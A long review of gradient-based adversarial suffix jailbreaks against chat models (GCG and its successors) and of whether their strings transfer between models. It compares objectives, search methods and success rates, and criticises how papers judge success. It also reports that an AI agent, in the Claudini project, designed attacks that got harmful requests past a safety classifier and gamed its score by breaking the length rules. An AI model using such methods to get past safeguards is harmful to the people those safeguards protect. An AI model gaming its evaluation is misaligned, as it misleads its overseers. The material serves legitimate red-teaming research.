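AutoPrompt did about as well as GCG at eliciting harmful behaviours from Vicuna, and the two tied at 98% on 100 new behaviours. A search good enough to break Vicuna therefore existed in 2020, but it needed the right objective. AutoPrompt's success rate on Vicuna rose from 25% to 95% when the goal changed from an exact string to an affirmative opening, so part of the advance lay in the objective. A good objective was not enough by itself, because PEZ and GBDA had it too and mostly failed. The search method also mattered against Llama-2, where AutoPrompt's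 single suffix worked on 35% of the new behaviours and GCG's on 84%.

Zou and colleagues guess at a related reason why nobody had managed this earlier. Attacks on classifiers had to preserve the meaning of the original text, so researchers tried to keep the changes small. But no added text should make a chat model give harmful instructions, so an attacker trying to get past its refusals can add anything.

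In the table, GCG succeeded on 56% of behaviours on Llama-2 when it made a separate suffix for each, but a single suffix made for 25 behaviours worked on 84% of new ones. This is surprising, because a suffix tailored to one request should do at least as well as a shared one. The most likely explanation is that many of the individual searches got stuck. The shared search used far more computation per step, and a sum of gradients over many requests may be a steadier guide than a single gradient. This explanation is incomplete, because AutoPrompt's success rate fell from 45% to 35% when it made a shared suffix. Even so, many of the requests on which the individual searches failed probably did have a working suffix.

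### Repeating the results

Other researchers have confirmed that GCG works on models of that generation, though often with lower success rates. Jain and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together and succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco. Eddoubi and colleagues used one suffix per request and succeeded 91% of the time on a later version of Vicuna and 40% on Llama-2. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which wasn't among the original targets, complied with only 11% of requests.

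The result for the universal suffix on Llama-2 has held up less well. Liu and colleagues used HarmBench, a later set of harmful requests with a trained classifier as its judge, and report 19.5% for ordinary universal GCG on new requests, compared with 84% for Zou and colleagues. Both the requests and the judge changed, so it's hard to say which caused the drop. The same method scored 84% on Mistral and 81% on Starling, two other open models, so the new benchmark wasn't harder across the board. The original 84% is best read as a result for one suffix on one rather repetitive benchmark, not as a general success rate against Llama-2.

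The way researchers count successes can matter nearly as much. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the same replies in two ways. When they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, GCG's success rate was 93% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and 69% on the slightly larger LLaMA-3.2-1B. When GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful, the rates fell to 63% and 40%.

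Tan and colleagues also attacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, and succeeded on only 4% of AdvBench requests. They conclude that larger models resist the attack better because their losses are more complicated and harder to search. Size may be the cause, but the three models also came from different developers and had different training. To save computation, they ran only 200 steps of 100 tests each, or 20,000 tests instead of the published 256,000. The 4% is therefore a lower bound on the full search's success rate, and the experiment doesn't show how much higher that rate would be.

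## How have later methods changed the search for a string?

*Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents designed their own attack algorithms, counts more than 30 descendants of GCG. Most keep GCG's basic loop, which uses the gradient to find candidate swaps and exact tests to choose among them, but change one part of it, such as the objective, the choice of swaps or where the string goes. A few methods produce strings without following a gradient.

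### What the search aims for

GCG's loss covers only the affirmative opening, so a suffix can score well and still fail. In the detective-novel example, the model might write "Sure, here is the name of the murderer" and then add that it can't spoil the ending. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025) designed DSN, short for *Don't Say No*, to make refusals less likely as well. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, do something similar with this loss:

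$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log p(x^{\star} \mid x) + \alpha \log p(r \mid x, x^{\star})$$

Here x is the request with its suffix, x* is the opening, and r is a refusal the model gave when the suffix was random. The second term falls as that refusal becomes less likely to follow the opening, and α sets the term's weight.

Even when the model doesn't refuse, it may write something useless after the opening, such as the name of the murderer in a different book. The attacker can't use the right answer as a target because they don't know it in advance. Instead, once the opening appears, TAO-Attack penalises the model's current continuation, which pushes the search towards others.

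Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025) introduced I-GCG, which changes the target. They thought a single template starting with "Sure" was too limiting, so they used more varied openings, including ones that describe the answer as harmful. I-GCG can also change several tokens in one step, and it starts from a suffix that already worked on an easy request.

Xu and colleagues tested these methods on a subset of AdvBench with 20-token suffixes. They filtered out stock refusals, had GPT-4 Turbo judge the rest, and confirmed the results by hand. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 54% of requests, while I-GCG and TAO-Attack both reached 100%. Much of I-GCG's success came from the suffix it started from. When every search began from the same fixed suffix and ran for up to 1,000 steps, I-GCG fell to 68% and TAO-Attack to 92%.

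Xu and colleagues also added TAO-Attack's parts one at a time. GCG with an I-GCG-style target succeeded 55% of the time, and a better choice of token swaps raised this to 65%. Adding the refusal term raised it to 100%. They conclude that suppressing refusals works better than rewording the target. However, they dropped the I-GCG-style target when they added the refusal term, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

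GJO, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Guiding Not Forcing*, drops the requirements that the reply follow a fixed pattern and match the target to its last token. The reasoning is that a search can waste effort on exact wording when many other replies would do. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested GJO in *Breadth Beats Depth* by making one string on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20 HarmBench requests and trying it on 200. HarmBench's classifier counted 64% of the replies as harmful, against 44% for GCG. When the string was transferred to seven other models, the average was 59%, against 53% for GCG, so the looser target helped less there than on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

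A search can also target the model's internal activations instead of its output. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) searched for suffixes that reduce activation along a known direction associated with refusal. After 200 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat, their most successful version avoided stock refusal phrases in 91% of replies, but HarmBench's classifier labeled only 1% of the replies harmful.

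### Which swaps to test

GCG ranks token swaps by the estimated change in loss, which depends on both the direction and the distance to the new token. Xu and colleagues argue that a search should consider direction and distance separately.

Suppose the current token's embedding is at (0, 0) and the gradient is (−1, 0), so the loss falls fastest to the right. Token A is at (3, 4) and token B at (2, 0).

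| | Estimated change in loss | Distance | Cosine of the angle to the downhill direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | −3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Token B | −2 | 2 | 1 |

GCG ranks A first. But A gets its better estimate from being far away, where the estimate is least reliable, and most of the distance is sideways. If the true loss at a point (u, v) is

$$\mathcal{L}(u,v) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}(u-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}v^2$$

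then it starts at 2, falls to 1 with token B and rises to 5.25 with token A. GCG's exact test would expose A as a bad swap, but A would still take up a place on the shortlist.

TAO-Attack first keeps the tokens with the highest cosine, then favours those with the largest estimated drop in loss. The second step matters because a token at (0.1, 0) also has a cosine of 1 but would barely change the loss. In the experiment above, this ranking raised success from 55% to 65% and cut the average search from 702 steps to 620. That is a useful gain, but smaller than the gain from changing the objective.

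Xu and colleagues also used Vicuna-7B to make one suffix and tried it on commercial models. TAO-Attack's suffix succeeded on 82% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 30% for GCG's, but on only 8% on GPT-4 Turbo and 4% on Gemini 2 Flash. The test requests included the 25 used to make the suffix, so the rates for new requests may be somewhat lower.

The gradient may not need to be exact. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) skip the backward pass and predict the gradient from the model's hidden state, the vectors it computes partway through a forward pass. They fit a linear formula to examples of hidden states and their true gradients. GCG then uses the predicted gradient to shortlist candidates, which it still tests exactly.

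Predicted and computed gradients gave similar success rates on HarmBench: 19% and 17% on Llama-2-7B, 51% and 49% on Qwen2.5-3B, and 4% and 5% on Qwen3-4B. These differences are within the margin of error. Searches with predicted gradients ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast, but the attacker has to fit a new formula for each model and kind of request. The speed-up also probably depends on the settings. With the original GCG's settings, nearly all of each step is spent on exact tests, so removing the gradient computation would save very little time.

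### A return to continuous variables

Soft-GCG, also from Cakar and colleagues, revives GBDA's approach of optimising a blend of token embeddings. The temperature starts high, so many tokens contribute to the blend, and then falls until each position is close to a single token. The search then takes the highest-scoring token at each position.

GBDA had almost never worked on chat models, but Cakar and colleagues report that Soft-GCG did better than GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat and took 2.5 minutes instead of 81. They also ran Soft-GCG on four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models that Google released in 2025. The success rate was 100% on the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, but that model's replies had become incoherent. The rate was 58% with one billion parameters, 34% with four billion and zero with twelve billion.

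The speed-up is large, but the evidence on success is weak. All these rates count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which is why incoherent replies could score 100%. The drop in success rate with model size doesn't show that larger models are safe, because Cakar and colleagues had limited computing power and ran only 500 steps on Gemma. Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens also makes the search harder, because Soft-GCG has to optimise a score for every token at every position.

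### Many short searches

GCG uses all its steps to improve one string, and an early choice can lead the search to a poor result. BOSS, a method by Xiao and colleagues, divides the same 500 steps among several searches. It runs ten searches of 30 steps each, picks the four most promising results, and continues each for 50 steps.

Later methods also change how the search chooses among candidate strings. GCG uses the total loss over all the training requests, which can keep falling on requests where the string already works while the string still fails on others. BOSS prefers strings that get the loss below a threshold on many requests, and it gives extra weight to the half of the requests with the highest losses. Suppose one string has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.2 on three requests, and another has 0.8 on each. Their average is the same, but the first may fail completely on the third request.

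With BOSS, GCG's success on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 44% to 79%, and its average on the seven other models rose from 53% to 70%. I-GCG and GJO also improved. The better transfer seems to come more from the new criteria for choosing strings than from the breadth of the search. When Xiao and colleagues ran many searches but chose the final string by average loss alone, average success on the other models was 57%. When they used the new criteria only for that final choice, it was 67%.

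The search time for GCG also fell from 471 minutes to 195. Both versions take 500 steps, so the drop must have another cause, perhaps running the short searches in parallel.

Their prompt template also tells the model how to begin its reply, which is an old manual jailbreak. Some of the success in every version may come from that instruction rather than from the string.

### Where the string goes

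Eddoubi and colleagues compared prefixes with suffixes and found no single best position, but moving a finished string can help it transfer to another model. Suffixes made on Llama-2 worked on 24% of requests to Vicuna when used as suffixes, and on 73% when success in either position counted. Trying the second position takes one extra query per request and no further search. It didn't help against Llama-2, where strings made on the other four models succeeded at most 1% of the time in either position.

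*SlotGCG* spreads the tokens over several places inside the request. Trying every place would take too long, so the method uses attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. It puts a test token in every gap and measures how much attention each test token receives from the tokens just before the reply. It then puts more of the adversarial tokens in the gaps that received more attention. The scoring takes about 0.2 seconds, and the paper reports success rates 14% higher on average than those of GCG-based attacks with strings at the end.

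In the pilot for *SlotGCG*, gaps with more attention tended to reach a lower loss, and they mostly kept their high scores as the search changed the tokens. But a position can evidently work without getting much attention. Eddoubi and colleagues found that with successful prefixes, most layers gave more attention to the request than to the prefix.

### A model that writes suffixes

GCG tests hundreds of candidate suffixes at every step and discards nearly all of them. Liao and Sun (2024) found in *AmpleGCG* that many of the discarded suffixes worked. They also found that some suffixes with a low total loss failed on the first token of the target response, so the model began with a word like "Sorry" instead. Liu and colleagues also found the first token to be the hardest.

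They therefore kept every candidate and tried them all. In a test of 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG's final suffix worked for 20% of them, but at least one candidate worked for 77%. Requests with at least one working suffix had about 12,000 on average.

Liao and Sun used these suffixes to train AmpleGCG, a language model that generates suffixes for a given request. An attacker needs white-box access to a source model to collect the training data, but can then use AmpleGCG against any chatbot that accepts text. AmpleGCG generates 200 suffixes for a request in about four seconds. Collecting the training data takes much longer. GCG took 122 hours for 100 requests, so at that rate the 445 requests used for the training data would take more than 500 hours.

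AmpleGCG succeeded on 99 of 100 test requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, as judged by a list of refusal phrases and a trained classifier. An attack on a request counted as a success if any of 200 suffixes worked, and an average of only 11 did. Each suffix therefore had about a 6% chance of success on average, and the high overall success rate comes mainly from making so many attempts.

To test transfer to other models, Liao and Sun trained a version of their method on suffixes from two Vicuna and two Guanaco models and tried it on 50 requests. They used stricter judges for this test, including GPT-4 and a manual check. With 400 suffixes per request, the method succeeded on 98% of requests against a 2024 version of GPT-3.5, but on only 12% against GPT-4. Going from one GCG suffix to 140 raised GCG's success rate from 12% to 56% on GPT-3.5, but only from 0% to 2% on GPT-4.

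### Search without gradients

AutoDAN searches for prompts with a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of prompts, combines and rewrites the ones that work best, and repeats. Scoring the prompts requires the model's output probabilities but not its gradients. The resulting prompts are readable, so filters for odd text are less likely to catch them.

Restricting the search to readable text seems to lower success only a little on weakly defended models but a lot on Llama-2. Xu and colleagues report that AutoDAN succeeded 100% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Mistral, but 26% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, about half of GCG's rate. Liao and Sun measured 40% on Llama-2. They also found almost no transfer, with at most 4% success on GPT-3.5 and none on GPT-4. Their table lists a running time of 14 minutes for AutoDAN and 122 hours for GCG. The 14 minutes may be for a single request, since covering all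 100 requests in that time would leave about eight seconds per search.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) uses random search, which is simpler still. The search changes part of the string at random and keeps the change if it makes the desired first word of the reply more likely. Each attempt takes one query, and the attacker needs only the output probabilities, so the method can be used on commercial models whose providers reveal them.

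The feedback is essential. Ciosek and colleagues added one random suffix to each HarmBench request, with no search, and the suffixes worked on 8% of requests on Llama-2-7B and 6% on Qwen2.5-3B. Since random text occasionally jailbreaks a model by luck, GCG's 17% on Llama-2-7B in the same study is less impressive than it looks.

### An AI agent that designs the search

In the methods above, people decided how to change the search algorithm. *Claudini*, from March 2026, gave that job to an AI coding agent, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent started with the code and results of 33 existing attacks. In each of about 100 rounds, it proposed a new algorithm, wrote it, ran it and looked at the results. It never wrote adversarial strings itself.

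Each attack had a fixed limit on arithmetic operations rather than steps, because a step of one method can take far more computation than a step of another. The main task was to find a 15-token string that, with no request around it, made a model output ten random tokens. Random targets have no meaning for an algorithm to exploit, so a low loss shows that the algorithm searches well.

For comparison, the researchers took the 25 best existing methods and tuned each one for 100 trials with Optuna, a program that automatically searches for good settings. The agent beat the best of these by its sixth experiment. On new random targets for Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest existing method had a loss of 4.0 with default settings and 2.5 after tuning, while the agent's best algorithm reached 0.26.

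The algorithms also worked on a different task. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model that Meta trained to ignore instructions planted in outside text. The attacks had to make it output one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The agent's best algorithm succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned existing method. The algorithm transferred to this model, but each attack still used white-box access to Meta-SecAlign to optimise new strings.

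A separate test targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. In two independent runs, the agent's algorithms got 75% and 80% of 40 harmful requests past it, while the best existing method got 48% past. That gap is harder to interpret because the existing methods ran without the extra tuning.

Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.1, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. Late in one run on the safeguard model, Claude began to game the score, for example by using longer strings than the rules allowed. This lowered the loss on the request it was training on, but didn't help on new ones. The results are therefore stronger evidence that existing methods had room for improvement than that AI can invent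 new kinds of attack.

### Why success rates from different papers rarely compare

Nearly every paper reports GCG as a baseline, often on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its reported attack success rates range from 0% to 76% in the papers discussed here, although they should be similar.

| Study | Test requests | One string for | GCG's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Subset of AdvBench | Each request | 54% |
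| Eddoubi and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | Each request | 40% |
| Liao and Sun | 30 from AdvBench | Each request | 20% |
| Liao and Sun | 100 from AdvBench, many chosen as difficult | Each request | 1% |
| Ciosek and colleagues | HarmBench | Each request | 17% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | All requests | 44% |
| Cakar and colleagues, by refusal phrases | Separate set of harmful requests | All requests | 76% |
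| Cakar and colleagues, by HarmBench's classifier | The same requests | All requests | 0% |

The last two rows describe the same replies, so the difference between them comes entirely from the judge. Cakar and colleagues also sent the requests with no suffix, and 39% of the replies still counted as successes because they contained none of the listed refusal phrases.

The choice of requests explains the 1% success rate that Liao and Sun report for GCG. They picked 56 of the 100 requests because GCG had already failed on them, even when success with any candidate it tested would have counted. This was a fair way to test whether AmpleGCG could solve hard cases, but it makes the gap between 1% and 99% a poor measure of how much better AmpleGCG is in general.

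Budgets and string lengths also differ between studies. Cakar and colleagues ran GCG for 200 steps, and Liao and Sun ran it for 1,000. Most studies use 20 tokens, but *Claudini* used 30 against the safeguard model. Some methods get one attempt per request and others get hundreds. Results also depend on the model attacked. GCG already reaches 98% on Vicuna in the tests of Xu and colleagues, so a new method's 100% there is almost no evidence of improvement.

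These differences can change which method comes out ahead. When Xu and colleagues made a string for each request, I-GCG succeeded 100% of the time on Llama-2 and GCG 54%, but when Xiao and colleagues made one string for all requests, I-GCG succeeded 30% of the time and GCG 44%. (*Claudini* uses the name I-GCG for a different method.) TAO-Attack matched or beat every other method in its own paper's tests on Llama-2, including an older variant, MAC, which it beat by 100% to 56%. In *Claudini*'s safeguard test, however, TAO-Attack succeeded 30% of the time and MAC 40%.

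## Does a string found on one model work on another?

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes made on open models also worked on several commercial chatbots. In April 2024, Meade, Patel and Reddy tried such strings on 13 open models and found that they had no effect on several. Their paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, was later retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. The two studies conflict less than the original title suggests. Strings sometimes transfer, but an attacker can't count on a particular string working on a particular model.

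### The original claim

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes, two on a pair of Vicuna models and one on the same pair plus two Guanaco models. They joined the three end to end to make a fourth, then tried all four on 388 AdvBench requests they hadn't used in the search.

| What the attacker sends | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
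| The request and an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The request and the better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| The request and the Vicuna-Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| The request and all three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Each of the four in turn, until one works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

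These effects were large at the time, though all five models are now obsolete. GPT-4 answered 8% of the requests with no attack and about 34% with the better Vicuna suffix, an increase of 26.5 percentage points. On GPT-3.5, the better suffix added 32.5 points, also reaching about 34%. The table gives the better of two suffixes for each model, so the two rates may come from different suffixes.

The last row counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes works. How much this raises the rate depends on whether the suffixes succeed on the same requests. Suppose each suffix works on 30% of requests. If they all work on the same 30%, trying four is no better than trying one, but if their successes are independent, at least one works on 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76% of requests.

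The five models differ a lot in how much trying more suffixes helps. On GPT-3.5, the long suffix succeeded on 79.6% of requests by itself, and the other three added only seven points. On GPT-4, trying all four raised the success rate from 34.5% for the best single suffix to 46.9%, so the suffixes must have succeeded on many of the same requests. The long suffix did worse than the short ones on GPT-4 because the model more often failed to interpret the input and returned a request for clarification. On PaLM-2, a Google model, trying all four nearly doubled the success rate of the best single suffix.

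PaLM-2 also had more chances to fail. Zou and colleagues set the GPT and Claude models to give their most likely reply, but sampled PaLM-2's replies partly at random because this made harmful ones more likely. They looked at eight replies and counted a success if any was harmful. A model that gives a harmful reply 5% of the time will give at least one in eight tries 34% of the time, and at least one in 32 tries (eight for each of four suffixes) 81% of the time. PaLM-2's single-suffix rates of 32% and 36% could therefore mean that only about one reply in twenty was harmful. The suffixes clearly had some effect, since PaLM-2 never complied without them, but its results aren't comparable with those of the other four models.

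Trying several suffixes is still a fair test of misuse, because a user who wants one forbidden answer can easily paste in four strings or regenerate the response eight times. But it's a poor test of whether a given string transfers, which the single-suffix rows measure better.

The figures in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table. The text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and the introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two together. In the text, the higher rates are also attributed to suffixes made on the two Vicuna models, but the 86.6% in the table includes the suffix made with Guanaco. The table is the safer source because it lists results for one suffix separately from results for several.

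Zou and colleagues also tested their suffixes on open models that they hadn't used in the search. The suffixes succeeded close to 100% of the time on several of these models, but markedly less often on ChatGLM-6B. Some of these successes are weak evidence of transfer, because an attacker wouldn't have needed a suffix. On Pythia-12B, telling the model to start with "Sure, here's" also worked nearly every time.

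Some of the successes on closed models needed human help. The researchers got the harmful Claude 2 reply printed in the paper after drawing the model into a word game. On GPT-3.5, one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the suffixes had failed, and got nearly all of them answered. The wording of the request evidently matters too, so a failed transfer doesn't always mean the string had no effect.

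### Why some targets were easier than others

During the four-model search, Zou and colleagues repeatedly tried the current suffix on models outside the search. In the first half of the run, the loss fell quickly and transfer improved, but in the second half the loss levelled off and transfer got worse. They suspect overfitting, meaning that the search had begun to exploit peculiarities of the four source models.

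The published transfer rates may not be the best possible, because they come from the suffix with the lowest loss in each 500-step run. A suffix from the middle of the run might have transferred better. But an attacker can't tell from the loss on the source models when transfer peaks, and would have to test suffixes on the target model.

Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which makes it a rough copy of GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues guessed that this was why GPT-3.5 was so much more vulnerable than Claude 2, since in research on images, attacks transfer much better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models.

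Their results only partly support this guess. The Vicuna suffixes did far better on GPT-3.5 than on either Claude model, but they did about as well on PaLM-2 as on GPT-3.5, though the eight tries inflated PaLM-2's rate. The choice of source models clearly mattered in some way, since the suffix made with Guanaco succeeded on 37.6% of requests to Claude 1, compared with 2.6% for the better Vicuna suffix. But this compares very few suffixes, so part of the gap could be luck.

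Zou and colleagues proposed testing this guess properly by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether strings made on each copy worked better on its original. They ran roughly the Claude half of this test, using LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs. A suffix made on these models had the highest average success rate across a set of closed models. But the average combines several targets, so it doesn't show whether the suffix worked especially well on Claude, as it should if the guess is right.

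### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues tested transfer on open models because companies might have patched their commercial models against known strings, or put filters in front of them, without telling anyone.

They used GCG with the same string length and number of tests per step as Zou and colleagues, and made strings on the same three groups of source models: Vicuna-7B alone, the two Vicunas, and the two Vicunas with the two Guanacos. For each group, they ran the search three times, for up to 24 hours each, and kept the string with the lowest loss from each run. They then tested the strings on all 13 models and used Llama-Guard, an open classifier for harmful content, to judge the replies.

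Their measure was the gain over the bare request:

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max(0,\ \text{ASR with the string} - \text{ASR without it})$$

Koala-7B, for example, gave harmful answers to 32% of the requests with no string appended. If a string raised this to 50%, the gain would be 18 points, but the raw rate of 50% would make the string look nearly three times as effective.

The strings transferred to some models. Those made on Vicuna alone also worked on Guanaco-7B, and strings from two of the three groups had some success on MPT-7B-Chat. But the mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta. These three models had refused every request without a string appended, and the measure can't go below zero, so a mean of zero implies that the strings produced no replies that Llama-Guard classified as harmful.

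Meade and colleagues tested transfer on the same 25 requests they had used in the search. That should be easier than transfer to new requests, which Zou and colleagues tested, so the choice of requests doesn't explain the poor results. A test on 25 requests can miss a small effect, since each request changes the success rate by four percentage points, but it wouldn't miss success rates like those in the original table.

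They then made 27 strings on the resistant Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models, using one or two models for each string, and again found no consistent transfer. Strings made on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa.

Strings failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2, but only the failure from the smaller model to the larger one is good evidence about transfer, because those strings often worked on the smaller model. Strings made on the larger model barely worked even there. They raised the success rate by an average of four percentage points, and two of the three never worked at all, so they could hardly be expected to work on another model.

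Meade and colleagues call transfer inconsistent if a string fails on most other models, and they call the search unreliable if most runs fail to find a good string. They don't rule out strings that transfer, but by their standard a method that sometimes breaks a commercial chatbot isn't universal.

### How far the two studies conflict

As a check, Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment under its original conditions. They used randomly chosen AdvBench requests to make three strings on the Vicuna and Guanaco models, then tried the strings on 388 other requests. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. Success rates on four open models were similar to those of Zou and colleagues, and higher on two of them. So neither group seems to have made a coding mistake, and most of the disagreement must come from what Meade and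 colleagues changed in their main experiment.

**The choice of the best string.** Zou and colleagues often reported the best of several strings, while Meade and colleagues reported the average of three. The difference can be large because two runs of the same search can produce strings of very different quality. The repeat experiment shows this even without transfer, with each string tested on new requests to the model it was made on:

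| Model | Zou and colleagues | Best of three strings (Meade and colleagues) | Mean of the same three | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 98% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 20.8 points |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84% | 59.7% | 38.0% | 19.8 points |

Reporting the best string instead of the average adds about 18 points on Vicuna and 22 on Llama-2. The best string may matter more to an attacker who can test strings on the target, but the average is needed to estimate how likely the next string is to work. These averages are rough because they come from only three runs.

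Meade and colleagues print a reply that shows a weakness of judging attacks by counting refusal phrases. They took a string made on one Starling model and tried it on the other, with a request for advice on shoplifting. The model began with "Sure" and then explained how to avoid theft. The printed part of the reply contains no stock refusal, so a phrase list would probably count it as a success, even though it doesn't help anyone steal.

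Zhang and colleagues scored attacks with two judges to measure how much the choice of judge can matter. For the optimised-suffix attack, the judges gave nearly the same scores on Vicuna but very different scores on three other open models.

| Model | No refusal phrase in the reply | Harmful according to a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 73.5% | 76.9% |
| ChatGLM | 62.5% | 21.0% |
| Marcoroni | 95.4% | 49.6% |
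| Llama-2-LoRA | 94.8% | 40.6% |

A phrase list can also undercount successes. When Zhang and colleagues simply told Vicuna how to start its reply, 28% of the replies counted as successes under the phrase list and 87% under the other judge. Vicuna often added a disclaimer to a harmful answer, and the list misclassified those answers as refusals. When the attack used a suffix, though, switching to a phrase list raised the measured success rate on three of the four models.

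Meade and colleagues cut replies off after 64 tokens, so Llama-Guard couldn't detect any harmful content that came later. They also didn't check whether a harmful reply answered the question.

Meade and colleagues note that 25 AdvBench requests contain the word "bomb", so they used a more varied set of 50 requests for their main experiment. A string that happens to work on one common topic scores lower on a varied set.

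The largest difference is probably in the target models. Most of the open models on which Zou and colleagues reported high success rates had light safety training, and Pythia complied with a one-line instruction. Meade and colleagues added Gemma and Starling, which had more safety training, and these were among the models on which transfer failed.

Llama-2-Chat is an exception because both groups tested it, and the evidence on it favours Meade and colleagues. Zou and colleagues name it among the models their strings transferred to and print a harmful reply from a Llama-2 chatbot, but their text gives no success rate for it. One success is compatible with a rate near zero. Meade and colleagues found no transfer to the 7-billion-parameter version from any source, and the strings of Eddoubi and colleagues almost never transferred to it.

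Results on the commercial models are mixed. Using the phrase list, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The single GCG suffix that Liao and Sun tried on GPT-4 in 2024 also failed. The original GPT-4 result could still be correct, since Zou and colleagues tested the March 2023 version. They also told OpenAI about the attack before publishing, which gave it time and reason to respond. Whatever the reason, GPT-4 seems to have become harder to attack this way within a year.

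### Preference training and fine-tuning

Meade and colleagues noticed that the most resistant models, Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, had all been trained on preferences. This training used either reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Less resistant models, such as Vicuna and Koala, had only gone through supervised fine-tuning on example replies.

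To look at this more closely, they fine-tuned the untuned version of Llama-2-7B in three ways:

- on replies written by Llama2-7B-Chat, to see whether a model could pick up resistance by imitation;
- on ordinary instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples;
- on replies that a base model had generated by following a few written principles.

Without an appended string, all three models looked safe. They gave harmful answers 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8% of the time, averaged over five sets of harmful requests. The model that imitated Llama2-7B-Chat did better on this test than Starling-7B-beta, which gave harmful answers 1.0% of the time.

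With strings, the order changed. When Meade and colleagues ran GCG directly on the fine-tuned models, its success rate rose sharply within the first few steps. GCG took much longer on Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta, and often failed. The fine-tuned models were also generally easier targets for transfer. Meade and colleagues tried strings from 21 sources and picked the best source for each target, which favours the attack. Even so, almost nothing transferred to Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-beta, whereas strings often transferred to Koala and to the model with 2,000 safety examples.

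The best comparison is with the model trained to imitate Llama2-7B-Chat. It started from the same base model, was trained on Llama2-7B-Chat's replies, and refused nearly as many requests that had no adversarial string, but it lacked Llama2-7B-Chat's resistance to GCG. A low rate of harmful answers to requests without adversarial strings is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will respond when one is added.

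It's less clear that preference training made the difference. Llama2-7B-Chat also had far more safety training of every kind than its imitator, so the amount of training could matter as much as the method. Two other models don't fit the pattern. OpenChat-3.5 resisted transferred strings without any preference training for safety, and strings transferred to GPT-3.5 in both studies even though it had preference training.

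The system text may partly explain which models resisted. Meade and colleagues gave Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat a long system text that told them never to give harmful answers, while Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT received only a general instruction to be helpful and polite. That could be why OpenChat behaved like the preference-trained models. It can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma resisted without any system text, and the three models that Meade and colleagues trained themselves were vulnerable even though their training included the long system text.

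Strings that worked on the fine-tuned models also tended to work on new requests. On four of these models, the gain was larger on 25 unseen AdvBench requests than on the 25 used in the search, and the strings also worked on requests for hate speech, which the search hadn't covered. Gains were smaller on a set of 100 requests from Anthropic's data. That set includes at least one harmless question, about which country the Dutch live in, so no attack could score 100% on it.

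### Later evidence

Researchers still describe transfer in different ways. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) call it surprising but "empirically well-established", and say the field lacks a rigorous analysis of when and why it happens. (Zico Kolter, who helped develop GCG, is a co-author.) Liu and colleagues wrote a year earlier that direct transfer was limited. Both can be right, since strings can transfer without doing so often.

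Liu and colleagues report that the success of GCG suffixes made on several models at once varied widely by target. On new HarmBench requests, with HarmBench's classifier as judge, the suffixes succeeded 84% of the time on Mistral, 78% on OpenChat-3.5 and 75% on Starling-7B-alpha, but only 16% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes made directly on each target had success rates within nine points of these. An attacker targeting any of the first three models would have been at little disadvantage without its weights.

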